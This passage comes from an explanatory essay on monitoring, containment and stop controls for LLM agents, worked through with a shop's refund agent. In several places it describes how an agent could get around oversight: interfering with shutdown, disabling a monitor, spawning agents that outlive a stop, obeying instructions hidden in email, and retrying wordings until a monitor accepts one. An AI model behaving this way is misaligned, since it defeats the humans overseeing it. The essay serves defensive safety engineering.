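2. The agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. The monitor removes certain kinds of tools, or replaces them with read-only versions.
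4. The agent continues in an isolated environment where the tools return realistic results but change nothing.

MI9 ends the run only if these levels fail to contain the risk. The fourth level lets staff observe a suspicious agent without exposing the shop to its actions, but it doesn't suit a live conversation. The simulated payment tool would confirm a £45 refund, and the agent would tell a real customer that the money was coming. To prevent this, staff would have to disconnect the customer from the agent as soon as the fourth level began.

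MI9 chooses a level by combining evidence of violations with a risk score for the agent. The score is based on twelve capabilities, each rated from 0 to 3, in three equally weighted groups: how independently the agent works, how much it adapts and how much it remembers. The same violation leads to stricter containment for an agent with a higher score. The score doesn't include how much money the agent can move, so the shop would have to add that separately.

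MI9 also measures drift using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Bhardwaj does, but it compares the agent with a separate baseline for each goal. An agent answering questions about deliveries opens the tracking page more often than one issuing refunds, and with a single baseline, that difference could register as drift. The monitor accepts a new baseline only when the agent's declared change of goal matches its behaviour. Drift raises the risk score but doesn't count as a violation, which is sensible because the measure doesn't detect a £180 refund.

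Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. One Gemini model generated the scenarios, a second generated the logs, and a separate instance of the first judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing logging software with a policy engine. MI9's advantage isn't surprising, because neither combination used the log entries about the agents' goals and plans. MI9 blocked only 57.8% of attempts during the run.

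The evaluation did not put a working agent through the four levels or measure whether agents completed their tasks. It therefore provides some evidence that MI9's event records help detect violations, but no evidence that milder containment preserves useful work, which is the main argument for having levels.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a paper from IBM, proposes a similar ladder. The first step limits how fast the agent can make certain calls. Later steps pause the agent, isolate it from sensitive resources and, in critical cases, activate a kill switch that permanently ends the run. A speed limit gives people time to react. If the shop caps each refund at £200, allows one every ten minutes and has staff who respond within half an hour, it can lose only about £600 between an alarm and the response. But the limit also holds the agent to 144 refunds a day, so a shop with 400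 refund conversations a day couldn't keep it in place for long.

Khan and colleagues also want measurable targets for stopping an agent. Their example is a hospital agent that the system must halt within 200 milliseconds of an unauthorized attempt to open patient records, with 99.9% reliability. Whether 200 milliseconds is fast enough depends on what the agent can do in that time. Knight Capital's router sent roughly 1,500 orders a second, so it would have sent about 300 more before such a stop took effect. Halting the agent also can't undo the disclosure of a record it has already opened, so the monitor would still need to check the request before it executes. Khan and colleagues describe how an organization could test the framework on 50 to 100 scenarios but report no results.

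### Asking a person

A pause is useful when the monitor can't decide but a person could, for example on whether a customer's photograph really shows a broken kettle. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, written by researchers from industry, universities and civil society, recommends that monitors either halt the agent or escalate to a person. It ties the strength of monitoring to three factors:

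- the stakes, such as access to financial data or effects on someone's health;
- reversibility, with payments, deletions and sent messages on the irreversible side;
- affordances, meaning what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

In this scheme the kettle refund and the email to the customer are both irreversible, so any pause has to come before them. The scheme doesn't rank a £45 payment against a £4,500 one, so a shop would have to work out its own thresholds. Partnership on AI reports no test of whether the three factors lead to good decisions.

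A system that refers cases to people also needs reviewers to answer them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, warn that reviewers of agents may end up like security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among security-centre staff. They add that reviewers need knowledge of the subject, because deciding whether an agent made a defensible judgement is harder than sorting alerts. They recommend concentrating the monitoring where the risk is highest. Anthropic took a comparable approach to screening its models' outputs with classifiers. It ran a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged, which cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

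Some companies avoid this staffing problem by asking the user. When OpenAI introduced an agent that could browse websites and log into accounts, it promised users that the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and that they could interrupt it at any time. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) objects that this treats the user as the responsible party. The objection applies strongly to the refund agent, because a customer who clicks "confirm" can't see the shop's eligibility records and has no reason to object to a refund that is too large.

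A pause also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. In one MI9 example, a bank transfer needs a manager's approval, and a violation is recorded if none arrives within 60 seconds. Wang and colleagues claim that late log events can make their rule engine miss violations but never make it halt legitimate work. This seems too strong, because if the manager approves after 50 seconds but the log entry arrives after 70, the engine could report a violation that never happened.

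One argument for preferring missed violations to false alarms is that wrongly halting legitimate work often does more harm. An organization can calculate whether this is true for its own work.

### Pause or stop, by expected cost

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes cheap monitors that learn only from healthy runs. In 2,823 runs they caught 71% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5%. Suppose the shop has such a monitor and 20 of its 400 daily conversations go wrong. The monitor catches about 14 of them and raises about 19 false alarms in the other 380. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

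p = 14.2 / (14.2 + 19) ≈ 0.43

Let L be the loss if the agent is wrong and nobody intervenes. A review costs £3 in staff time and waiting, and the reviewer recognizes 90% of the real problems. If the shop stops the agent instead, an employee handles the case from the beginning, which costs £12 and, for simplicity, always ends well. The expected costs are:

- carry on: pL
- pause: 3 + p(1 − 0.9)L
- stop: 12

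| Possible loss | Carry on | Pause | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 credit | £2.14 | £3.21 | £12 |
| £45 kettle | £19.25 | £4.92 | £12 |
| £600 washing machine | £256.63 | £28.66 | £12 |

With these costs, the shop should ignore alarms about losses below £8, pause the agent for losses between £8 and £210, and stop it for larger ones. The choice between pausing and stopping depends heavily on how reliably the reviewer recognizes real problems. If a tired reviewer recognizes only half of them, pausing over the kettle costs £12.62, and stopping becomes slightly cheaper.

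The calculation assumes that nothing gets worse during the pause. If the toaster from the cancelled order leaves the warehouse at five o'clock, a review at six is too late to stop it, so the shop should add the expected cost of waiting to the cost of a pause. The agents that produced the 71% figure mostly ran on small models, and their failures included loops and repeated tool errors. But an incorrect refund can look like a normal run, so a shop would need to measure its own detection rate. Even at 71%, about six of the 20 bad conversations would raise no alarm and therefore trigger no response on the ladder.

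### When stopping causes harm

Stopping the software doesn't always stop what it was controlling. If the computer driving a car at 108 km/h shuts down, the car keeps moving with nobody steering it. Even if the brakes then automatically slow it at 5 m/s², the car travels another 90 m and stops in a lane of fast traffic. The safe state is probably stopped on the hard shoulder, and some controller has to keep working until the car gets there.

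Stopping a financial agent can also create risk. Wang and colleagues point out that stopping a trading agent halfway through its run may leave the bank with a purchase and no second trade to protect it against a fall in price. Stopping an agent that supervises risk may leave an entire trading desk without that supervision.

Engineers can design safe states into a task such as a database migration. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 100,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old record once it has copied it. If someone stops the agent after 60,000 records, neither database is complete, and the shop's website can't use either one alone. The agent could instead copy all the records, compare the two databases, switch the website over, and delete the old records last. Until the switch, the old database is complete and the shop can stop the agent at almost any time. Customers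 may change their addresses in the meantime, so the agent has to update the copies before it switches.

The agent also needs a way to continue after the stop. AWS recommends saving the state of a long workflow at every transition so that operators can resume it from the point of failure. For the migration, the saved state could be a list of the records already copied and checked. Without that list, a new agent would have to start again or guess where the old one had stopped.

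If the shop stops the agent after it sends a refund request but before it receives confirmation, nobody knows whether the £45 went out. A replacement agent that tries again might pay twice, while one that assumes success might leave the customer without a refund. The shop can safely resend the request if it attaches a unique reference to each refund and uses a payment service that ignores repeated requests with the same reference.

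Once the money has arrived, stopping the agent only prevents further payments, and the customer still needs an email. A safe state can also expire. A hovering drone's battery runs out, and a case left on hold overnight is harmless unless the customer's deadline for returning the kettle is midnight. The monitor therefore needs a list of the obligations that remain at each point where the agent might stop, and when each is due.

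### Undoing an action

A database can completely reverse a group of changes until the program commits them, or makes them permanent. After that, an operator can restore an earlier copy, but this also discards everyone else's changes since the copy was made. If the shop restores last night's order database to remove twelve wrong edits, it also loses today's 400 genuine orders. The shop can keep those orders by reversing the twelve edits individually, but only if the trace contains the old values and nobody has changed those records again.

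Outside a database, undoing an action usually means taking another action to offset it. The shop can ask the customer to return the extra £135, but the customer may refuse or have already spent it. The shop can also send a second email to correct a misleading one, but by then the customer may have followed the instruction in the first email to throw away the kettle.

After an operator reverses a refund, the agent's trace still contains the original confirmation, so the agent may tell the customer that the money is coming. To prevent this, the harness has to add the reversal to the trace. Deleting the original refund instead would be worse, because the monitor needs it for the running totals and staff need it to find out what went wrong.

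Delaying an action is often easier than undoing it. The shop could hold each email for ten minutes, pay the day's refunds together every evening, and mark records as deleted for a month before erasing them. The delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice a mistake and respond, so ten minutes doesn't help if staff review alarms once an hour. Delays also have a drawback for customers, who won't like waiting until evening for a refund that used to be instant.

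### Handing over to something simpler

A fallback can finish the urgent part of a job after the monitor has flagged the agent as unreliable. For the refund agent, it might be a short script that reads the payment record, emails the customer an approved message and opens a case for a colleague. The script serves the same purpose as the drone's braking controller, and it doesn't need to settle the complaint.

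The monitor has to verify that the fallback can handle the current state. If the refund has gone through but the email hasn't, the script must not send the customer a message that the request is still under consideration. It also needs a message for when the payment's outcome is unknown. A handover to staff fails if nobody is working, for example at three in the morning, so the script should give the customer a realistic time for a reply.

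Khan and colleagues suggest switching a misbehaving agent to a read-only or search-only mode, which keeps it partly useful. The refund agent could still tell customers where their parcels are. Even with read-only access, though, it could reveal one customer's order to another, so the shop should at least restrict the agent's lookups to orders whose owners have been verified.

### A stop the agent can't block

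A stop button that works by sending the agent a message asking it to stop depends on the component that has just failed. The agent might be stuck in a loop and never read the message, or it might be following instructions that an attacker hid in a customer's email. In experiments, some language models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

The control should therefore act on something outside the agent. For the refund agent, the strongest option is to cancel its credentials at the payment service, which then rejects every payment the agent requests. Ending the agent's process is less reliable by itself, because the agent may have started other agents or scheduled a payment for later. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking such delegation so that a restriction on one agent also applies to any agents it created.

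Detection should also be independent of the agent, for similar reasons. Khan and colleagues propose "guardian agents" that run in parallel with the main agent and don't rely on its reports about itself. A guardian that runs on the same model may still make the same mistakes, which may help explain why Sah and colleagues' verifier let so many invented identifiers through. A program that looks up each order number wouldn't have this problem.

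The monitor can also crash, or the agent might disable it if both have access to the same machine. To guard against this, the payment service can accept refunds only with a permit that the monitor renews every ten seconds. If the monitor stops working, refunds automatically stop within ten seconds. But every fault in the monitor then interrupts refunds for all customers, so the shop has to keep the monitor simple and reliable.

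Even a stop control that satisfies the law needs regular tests under the conditions in which the shop would use it, with payments pending and emails unsent. A test may show that the fallback script uses the same credentials as the agent. Cancelling those credentials would stop the wrong refunds, but it would also prevent the script from telling customers what had happened. The script should have its own credentials, with permission to read payment records and send approved emails but not to pay anyone.

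## Whether the guarantees carry over to agents without physical quantities

Runtime assurance protects a drone even if nobody understands the neural network that flies it. Nobody fully understands the language model behind a refund agent either, so the same kind of monitor might offer the same kind of guarantee there. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue for extending safety filters, which change a controller's command only as much as safety requires, from vehicles to conversations. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) treat the language model as a feedback controller and its software environment as the system it controls.

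*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful, calling the adaptation of Simplex to language-model agents an open question because these agents fail through faulty probabilistic reasoning and ignored protocols rather than through broken hardware or explicit logic errors. That is not a strong objection by itself, because the Simplex proof covers every command the network might issue, whatever the reason a command is bad. But the proof also depends on facts about the drone and its surroundings, and the shop may not have matching facts about refunds.

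Copying the architecture doesn't supply those facts. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial plants, borrows Simplex's separation between an untrusted proposer and an independent checker, but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees. Nesti and colleagues point out that even for machines, engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

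### The argument for transfer

The argument that a monitor can protect the shop as it protects the drone has six premises:

1. The monitor can measure every part of the state that matters for safety.
2. A model limits how far the state can change between checks.
3. There is a distance to the boundary, so the monitor can act before the agent crosses it.
4. A safe fallback is available from every state that the monitor permits.
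5. Every action with consequences passes through the monitor.
6. The monitored system does not adapt to the monitor.

If all of them are true, the agent stays within the boundary whatever it tries to do.

### Measuring the state

The monitor measures the drone's position to within a metre. The shop's order record is more precise about money, giving the price as exactly £45. But a refund conversation also depends on things that no record contains, such as whether the kettle is broken and how the customer understood the last email. Bajcsy and Fisac include a person's beliefs and intentions in the state of a conversation, and acknowledge that the AI system can't observe them.

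Baheri and Wei reduce the whole transcript to a short list of true-or-false facts relevant to the monitor's rule, such as whether an irreversible call has already executed. This works only if, given those facts and the next call, nothing else in the transcript helps predict what will happen. Suppose a colleague has already refunded the kettle by phone, and the list has no entry for phone refunds. The monitor can't distinguish this case from one in which nobody has paid, even though the £45 call would now pay the refund twice.

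Baheri and Wei calculate what such gaps cost. Their upper limit on the probability of harm rises by at most

T·η/2

where T is the number of calls and η measures how much the missing history can change a call's outcome. If it can shift one percentage point of probability between outcomes, η is 0.02 and the limit rises by up to one point per call. That adds four points for a four-call refund, but 50 points for a 50-call task, which leaves little worth certifying.

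### Change between checks

At 10 m/s, the drone covers 5 m in half a second. The refund total has no limit on how fast it can grow, but the monitor doesn't need one if it inspects every call before the call executes. At most one call can then change the total between two checks, and the monitor can calculate that call's effect in advance.

This covers only effects that someone has thought of. Baheri and Wei require a list of every state that each call might lead to. Extra entries only make the risk estimate more cautious, but if an entry is missing, the guarantee no longer holds.

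Physical models are more forgiving because similar commands usually have similar results. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, assume this in the form of a Lipschitz condition:

‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ ≤ L‖z₁ − z₂‖

Here z combines a robot's state with its command, f gives the next state, and the constant L limits how much a small difference in z can grow. Under this condition, 600 recorded steps can be used to bound the robot's movement in situations that the recording did not cover. Order numbers 4417 and 4471 also look close, but the result of refunding one does not help predict the result of refunding the other.

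Errors in a physical model also tend to cause damage in proportion to their size. A drone whose brakes are a fifth weaker than the engineers assumed overshoots its stopping point by 2.5 m, but the damage from an overlooked side effect of a tool call has no comparable limit.

### Room to act early

The monitor has to intervene 16 m from the edge because a drone can't stop instantly. If the monitor refuses the £180 refund call, though, no money moves, so it can wait until the agent proposes a call that would break the limit. The lack of a distance is therefore a smaller problem than it first appears.

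Events outside the monitor's control are a problem, as when the warehouse ships a toaster after the refund. People's actions can also be outside its control. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The chatbot recommends a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. A filter cannot block the child's action, so it has to change the chatbot's advice beforehand to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

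A car approaching stopped traffic and a chatbot talking to a child both have to act early. The car's monitor can calculate the braking distance, but the chatbot's filter has to predict what the child will do with a sentence. Bajcsy and Fisac want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour. Applied literally to the chatbot, this standard might forbid all advice about microwaves, and they acknowledge that rigidly assuming the worst about people has made machines too cautious.

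Harm can also build up from small steps. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that merges assertively without hitting anyone but sets off a chain of braking behind it. A running total catches this kind of harm for refunds, but nobody keeps one for how much an agent has frustrated a customer. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) replaces distance with a numerical "failure margin", which has to be defined or learned.

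### A safe fallback

Baheri and Wei give every agent an action called HALT, which ends the run and hands control to a person. They assume that halting is safe from any state in which the harm hasn't already happened. This is usually true of the refund agent, since waiting until morning for £45 does a customer little harm. But if she writes at three in the morning that the kettle is smoking, halting is dangerous because it leaves her message in a queue. The shop could prepare a fixed reply telling her to cut the power and call the fire service, but the monitor would have to detect the emergency before sending that reply.

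The fallback doesn't have to do the agent's whole job. *GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to a hierarchy of learned agents used in engineering. Its trusted level uses conventional tools, such as a validated solver or an algorithm for avoiding other aircraft, and a rules engine selects between these tools and the agents. The shop could similarly use a script to calculate the refund whenever the monitor rejects the agent's amount.

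No conventional tool writes tactful answers to angry customers, which is probably one reason the shop bought an agent. A second copy of the same language model would be a poor fallback because it would probably have the same faults. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

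### Routes around the monitor

On the drone, the network's commands reach the rotors only through the switch, and an engineer can confirm this by checking the wiring. The refund agent has more ways to affect the world. It can trigger a payment by marking an order "returned", without calling the payment tool. It can also do harm by talking. If it tells a customer to throw the kettle away and buy a better one at the shop's expense, she may have spent the money before any payment call reaches the monitor.

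The shop can close many of these routes by giving the agent as few permissions as possible. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this, along with interfaces that accept only inputs of a fixed type. If only a separate payment gateway holds the bank credentials, the agent can't pay anyone directly unless it obtains them. Software can be stricter than machinery here, because a missing permission blocks an action completely.

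But the shop can't remove the agent's ability to write to customers without making it useless. The shop could send every message through the monitor, but the monitor would then have to judge what the messages mean.

### Agents and customers that adapt

A language-model agent reads each refusal and tries something else, so it may find a wording or a series of small payments that its monitor allows. A drone's network doesn't normally search for gaps in its monitor.

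The guarantee doesn't require a passive agent. The drone's theorem covers even malicious controllers, provided they stay within the limits it assumes. Baheri and Wei's guarantee covers any agent that executes only permitted calls, even if it bases its choices on the entire conversation. Adaptation matters only when one of the other premises sometimes fails. Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts 1% of misleading emails, and its errors are independent. An agent that tries one misleading email has a 1% chance of getting it accepted, but an agent that tries up to 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting one accepted.

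Customers also adapt. Baheri and Wei consider only environments that don't respond to the agent's identity. A file system meets this condition because it carries out a deletion the same way whoever requests it. A fraudster violates it because once he finds a story that this shop's agent believes, he will use it again, and last month's logs will then underestimate the risk. A fixed cap on refunds still holds, since it doesn't depend on how often anyone tries to cheat.

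The premises therefore hold for some requirements and fail for others:

| Premise | Total refunded stays under a cap | A robot steered by a language model hits nothing | The agent acts in the customer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is measurable | Exactly | Within the sensors' error | Only in part |
| Change between checks has a limit | One checked payment at a time | Set by speed and brakes | No known limit |
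| There is a distance to the boundary | Pounds left under the cap | Metres | No agreed scale |
| A safe fallback exists | Refuse the payment | Brake | Silence can also do harm |
| Every action passes the monitor | If only the gateway can pay | If every motor command does | Every sentence counts |
| Adaptation doesn't matter | Yes, if the rows above hold | Yes, if the rows above hold | No, if a language model is the judge |

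### Exact digital quantities

Suppose the payment gateway keeps a total S of the agent's refunds and has a cap C. When the agent requests a refund of a, the new total is

S′ = S + a if S + a ≤ C; otherwise S′ = S, and the gateway pays nothing.

If S starts at or below C, it can never exceed C, because the gateway refuses any change that would take it above C. The proof is by induction, like the one for the drone's stored escape route, but it needs fewer assumptions. The gateway reads the total without error, no physical disturbance such as wind can push the total over the cap, and a refusal takes effect immediately.

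The same reasoning applies to access rights. If every grant of permission passes through a gateway that blocks anything outside an approved set, the agent never holds a permission outside that set. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* also has a supervisor enforce budgets and end runs, and it is just as easy to prove that a limit on the number of calls holds.

The total, S, still has to match the money actually refunded. If the agent could record a £200 reversal that never happened, S would fall by £200 and the gateway would allow another £200 of refunds. The gateway should therefore lower S only after the bank confirms that the money has come back.

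A cap of £500 a day limits the shop's losses from refunds, but all £500 could go to the wrong people. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that propose changes to cloud infrastructure. Its gate enforces the procedure for admitting a change, but confidence that the change makes sense remains probabilistic.

### A language model that steers a machine

When a language model controls a robot, the physical quantities are still there. Hafez and colleagues had GPT-4o steer a small wheeled robot in simulation and a miniature car in a laboratory. Their safety layer works as follows:

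1. The model receives the robot's position, its distance readings and the goal as text, and returns a plan of three steps, or five for the car.
2. When an obstacle is near, the layer calculates a region containing every position that the robot could reach under this plan, allowing for noise.
3. If the region overlaps an obstacle, the layer adjusts the commands and checks again.
4. If it finds no safe version in time, the robot follows its last safe plan, which ends in a stop.

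The proof shows that the robot stays safe if it starts in a safe state, can brake to a stop within a fixed number of steps, and senses every obstacle instantly, provided that the obstacles do not move and the noise stays within known limits. The robot had no collisions in the tests. The proof does not depend on how well the language model reasons, so the guarantee carries over in full at the level of motor control.

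The theorem doesn't cover whether the robot reaches its goal, so a robot that never moves satisfies it. Hafez and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt could make planning fail altogether. They also had to set a minimum speed in the prompt to stop the model from answering zero.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of control systems that include language models, compares several places to put the model. It finds the best balance of guarantees and capability where the model only adjusts the settings of a controller that engineers have already certified, and the weakest guarantees where the model issues commands directly. A filter like the one Hafez and colleagues built can add a guarantee against collisions, but it can't determine whether a collision-free command was the right one.

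*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Earlier filters for vehicles mainly deal with collisions, road boundaries and whether single manoeuvres are feasible. The framework also checks whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget after a command. These checks depend on a correct statement of the mission, so a delivery robot could pass all of them on its way to the wrong house if a language model misread the address.

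The physical guarantee can also fail without any visible fault. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), by Or, who founded and runs the company STATE16, defines a silent failure as one where the system authorizes an action that is invalid in the true situation, or that the available evidence doesn't support. Its example is a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s, which needs 0.95 m of clearance according to a stopping-distance calculation like the drone's. An obstruction blocks part of the view, so the robot can rely on only 0.8 m, but an out-of-date map shows the aisle as clear. A filter for harmful language passes the instruction "move to the target pallet", and the low-level controller accepts the speed because it relies on the map. The robot drives on while all its software appears to work normally.

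Or points out that a barrier function doesn't solve this, because it doesn't determine whether the position estimates it receives are valid. Under Or's definition, the drive is a failure even if the aisle turns out to be empty. That seems right, since getting lucky on one trip doesn't justify approving the next. The example is an illustration rather than a test, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

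### Why a guard needs a trustworthy model of the world

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) build a general argument from the robot's map problem. Engineers justify confidence in critical systems by understanding them almost completely. Testing alone can't replace that understanding, because it would take about 115,000 years to confirm that an aircraft meets civil aviation's limit of one dangerous failure in a billion flight hours.

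Nobody understands a large neural network well enough for this, so Bloomfield and Rushby rely on simpler guards, as Simplex does. The guards must check the network's actions against a description of its surroundings, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a world model. If machine learning produced the world model, the guard inherits the model's mistakes, and "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

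They call a system assuredly guarded only if its guards use no AI or machine learning to perceive the world or choose actions. An unmanned aircraft that must stay within a block of airspace can qualify, because conventional navigation equipment can locate it. A self-driving car generally can't, because its guard needs machine learning to find other road users and read signs.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and it never established where she was going.

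By this standard, the refund agent's payments are easier to guard than a self-driving car, even though they involve no physics. The guard can read the price from the order database with ordinary software. Where the guard gets its information therefore matters more than whether the task is physical or digital. The shop loses this advantage if a language model extracts the price from the customer's messages, as can happen in VeriGuard.

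Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the job so that an assured guard is possible. For example, a shuttle bus with its own track doesn't need to recognize pedestrians. Similarly, the shop could let the agent refund only the amount in the order record, and only to the original card.

Adding a second, different neural network helps more if the two make independent errors. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish this independence, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret.

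Their standard for aircraft is stricter than most shops need. They accept that testing could give adequate confidence in applications that pose no immediate threat to life. If the shop checked about 3,000 representative emails and found none misleading, it could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is misleading. At 400 conversations a day and one email each, the shop could collect that many in about a week, but someone would still have to judge each one.

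### Acting in the customer's interest

Suppose the customer asks for her £45 back, but the same kettle now costs £70 and the warranty entitles her to a free replacement. A refund serves her interest if she no longer wants a kettle, but otherwise it leaves her £25 worse off than the replacement would. The order record doesn't show whether she still wants one, so the monitor can't measure the most important part of the state.

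The guarantees' other premises are also hard to meet here. The monitor has no scale for measuring how close the agent is to giving bad advice. Refusing to answer is not a safe fallback if it leaves the customer unaware of the replacement. Harm can come from any sentence the agent writes or leaves out. If another language model judges the advice, the agent may learn which phrases get approved.

Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion about broad principles such as fairness or avoiding harm. A guard can apply these only if it has an accurate model of the situation. For example, when someone asks a language model to rewrite a text, the guard may be unable to tell whether the person is improving their own English or plagiarizing. In 2024, they described language models as largely lacking any model of the world. That claim is harder to defend for current systems, but their conclusion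 doesn't depend on it. They want evidence that the guard's model of the situation is accurate, and using a capable language model doesn't by itself provide that evidence.

Bensalem and colleagues, who argue for a three-layer architecture, add that nobody designing the system can list all the ways a language-model agent might fail. The shop can list some of them. For example, it could require the agent to mention a free replacement whenever the warranty covers one, and a program can check this if staff have approved the wording. An agent that obeys this exact rule could still push the customer towards the wrong choice.

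Bajcsy and Fisac narrow the problem differently, by treating a person's values as goals to pursue and only critical needs, such as avoiding injury or ruinous financial loss, as limits the system must never break. A rule against advising a customer to use a kettle with damaged wiring is easier to check than a rule to act in her interest. But they concede that even limits like keeping metal out of microwaves are hard to write out in full.

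### Monitors learned from examples

Staff may recognize a misleading email even if they can't write down what makes it misleading. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) propose monitors for such cases, where engineers have examples but no specification.

The monitor stores the data a neural network used for each past decision, or the features the network extracted, and records whether the decision was correct. It groups similar cases and draws a box around each group. It accepts a new case that falls inside a box of correct decisions and rejects one that falls inside a box of incorrect decisions. Cases in uncertain boxes get no guarantee. The proposal is for safety-critical machines, but a shop could try the method on old emails that staff have marked as fair or misleading.

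The guarantee has the form

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

which means that, with confidence above 1 − δ, the error rate is no higher than ε. Suppose 300 new emails fall inside a box of fair ones, and staff find that none is misleading. If the true error rate in that box were 1% or more, the chance of such a clean result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The shop can therefore claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The emails have to be new, because the ones that determined the shape of the box can't also serve as an independent test of it.

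The shop also needs to know how many future emails will fall inside reliable boxes. Bensalem and colleagues describe separate estimates for the error rate within a box and for this coverage, but leave combining them to future work. They acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than a deterministic one, which rules out failures entirely, but they consider a deterministic guarantee infeasible in uncertain environments.

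The argument for such monitors is that a shop without a specification has no rule to enforce exactly. A monitor with a measured error rate is then more useful than a judgment whose error rate is unknown, and staff can review the emails that fall outside the reliable boxes.

The number of decisions also matters. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), which covers monitors that estimate statistical properties from a single run, distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A pointwise sound monitor gives a correct verdict at any particular moment with probability 1 − δ. A uniformly sound monitor has the same probability of giving no wrong verdicts during the whole run. If δ is 1% and the monitor gives 400 verdicts a day, pointwise soundness allows an average of four wrong verdicts a day, while uniform soundness allows a 1% chance of any wrong verdict during the whole run. A shop should therefore ask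 which kind a supplier means.

Both kinds count all errors equally, however much harm each one does. Ma and colleagues point out that the most dangerous situations are often the rarest in the data, and that better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent. The 300 test emails probably don't include one about a smoking kettle. A short, polite email telling the customer to keep using it might fall well inside a box of fair emails. The shop could send every conversation that mentions smoke, fire or injury to a member of staff, but someone has to think of that rule and write it down.

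## Probabilistic and learned substitutes for physical dynamics

A drone's monitor can use equations of motion to predict whether braking now will stop the drone in time. Nobody has such equations for a conversation about a broken kettle, so researchers have tried substitutes. A safety score learned by trial and error and a Markov chain fitted to old traces both estimate the danger. Three-layer contracts would combine such estimates into a bound for the whole system. Guaranteed safe AI aims for a proof, but the proof's reliability depends on the accuracy of its world model.

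### A learned safety score

The drone's safe set contains the states from which it can still stop. *From Refusal to Recovery*, which Bajcsy and Fisac co-wrote, describes how to learn a similar set for a language-model agent. It starts from a failure margin ℓ, a number that is negative when the system has failed. For a shopping agent, ℓ is the budget minus the cart total. The safety value of a situation is then

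V(z) = max over policies π of ( min over times t of ℓ(s_t) )

Here z is the model's internal representation of recent observations and actions, and s_t is the true state at time t. V is the smallest margin that occurs if the agent does the best it can from now on. If V is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failure.

For a shopping cart, only the margin at checkout matters. Suppose the budget is $50 and the cart holds ten items costing $14, $13, $12, $11, $10, $10, $9, $9, $8 and $8. The agent can remove five of them before checkout, but it starts with the cheap ones:

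| Removed so far | Cart total | Margin now | Best margin still possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $104 | −$54 | +$6 |
| $8 | $96 | −$46 | +$4 |
| $8, $8 | $88 | −$38 | +$1 |
| $8, $8, $9 | $79 | −$29 | −$2 |

Every removal improves the current margin, but after the third one the agent can no longer get within the budget. A monitor that computes the last column would stop the agent from removing the $9 item and would remove the $14 item instead.

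A program can compute this column exactly by sorting the prices. For situations without such a shortcut, the researchers trained a small language model, ReGuard, in a simulator, using the margins that resulted from its actions. ReGuard estimates Q(z, a), the safety value after action a. If Q is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes its own action. ReGuard doesn't need access to the agent's internals, so the same copy can protect different agents.

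In the main test, a simulated car had to pass obstacles. The car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when ReGuard did all the steering, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a controller with access to the simulator's true state. The researchers also tried a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a good recovery policy barely helped, because by the time it raised an alarm the car often had no room left to recover, the same problem the drone has 8 m from the edge.

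ReGuard's monitor recognized only 56% of the actions after which the recovery policy couldn't prevent a failure. It overestimates what that policy can do, so it sometimes intervenes too late. In a Simplex design, by contrast, engineers verify what the fallback can do before they rely on it.

The other tests are weaker evidence. In the shopping test, ReGuard got seven of the eight starting carts within budget and the model it was trained from got five, but GPT-4o also got seven without any special training. In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, and raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. But ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering action, so it only had to decide when to give advice and how to word it.

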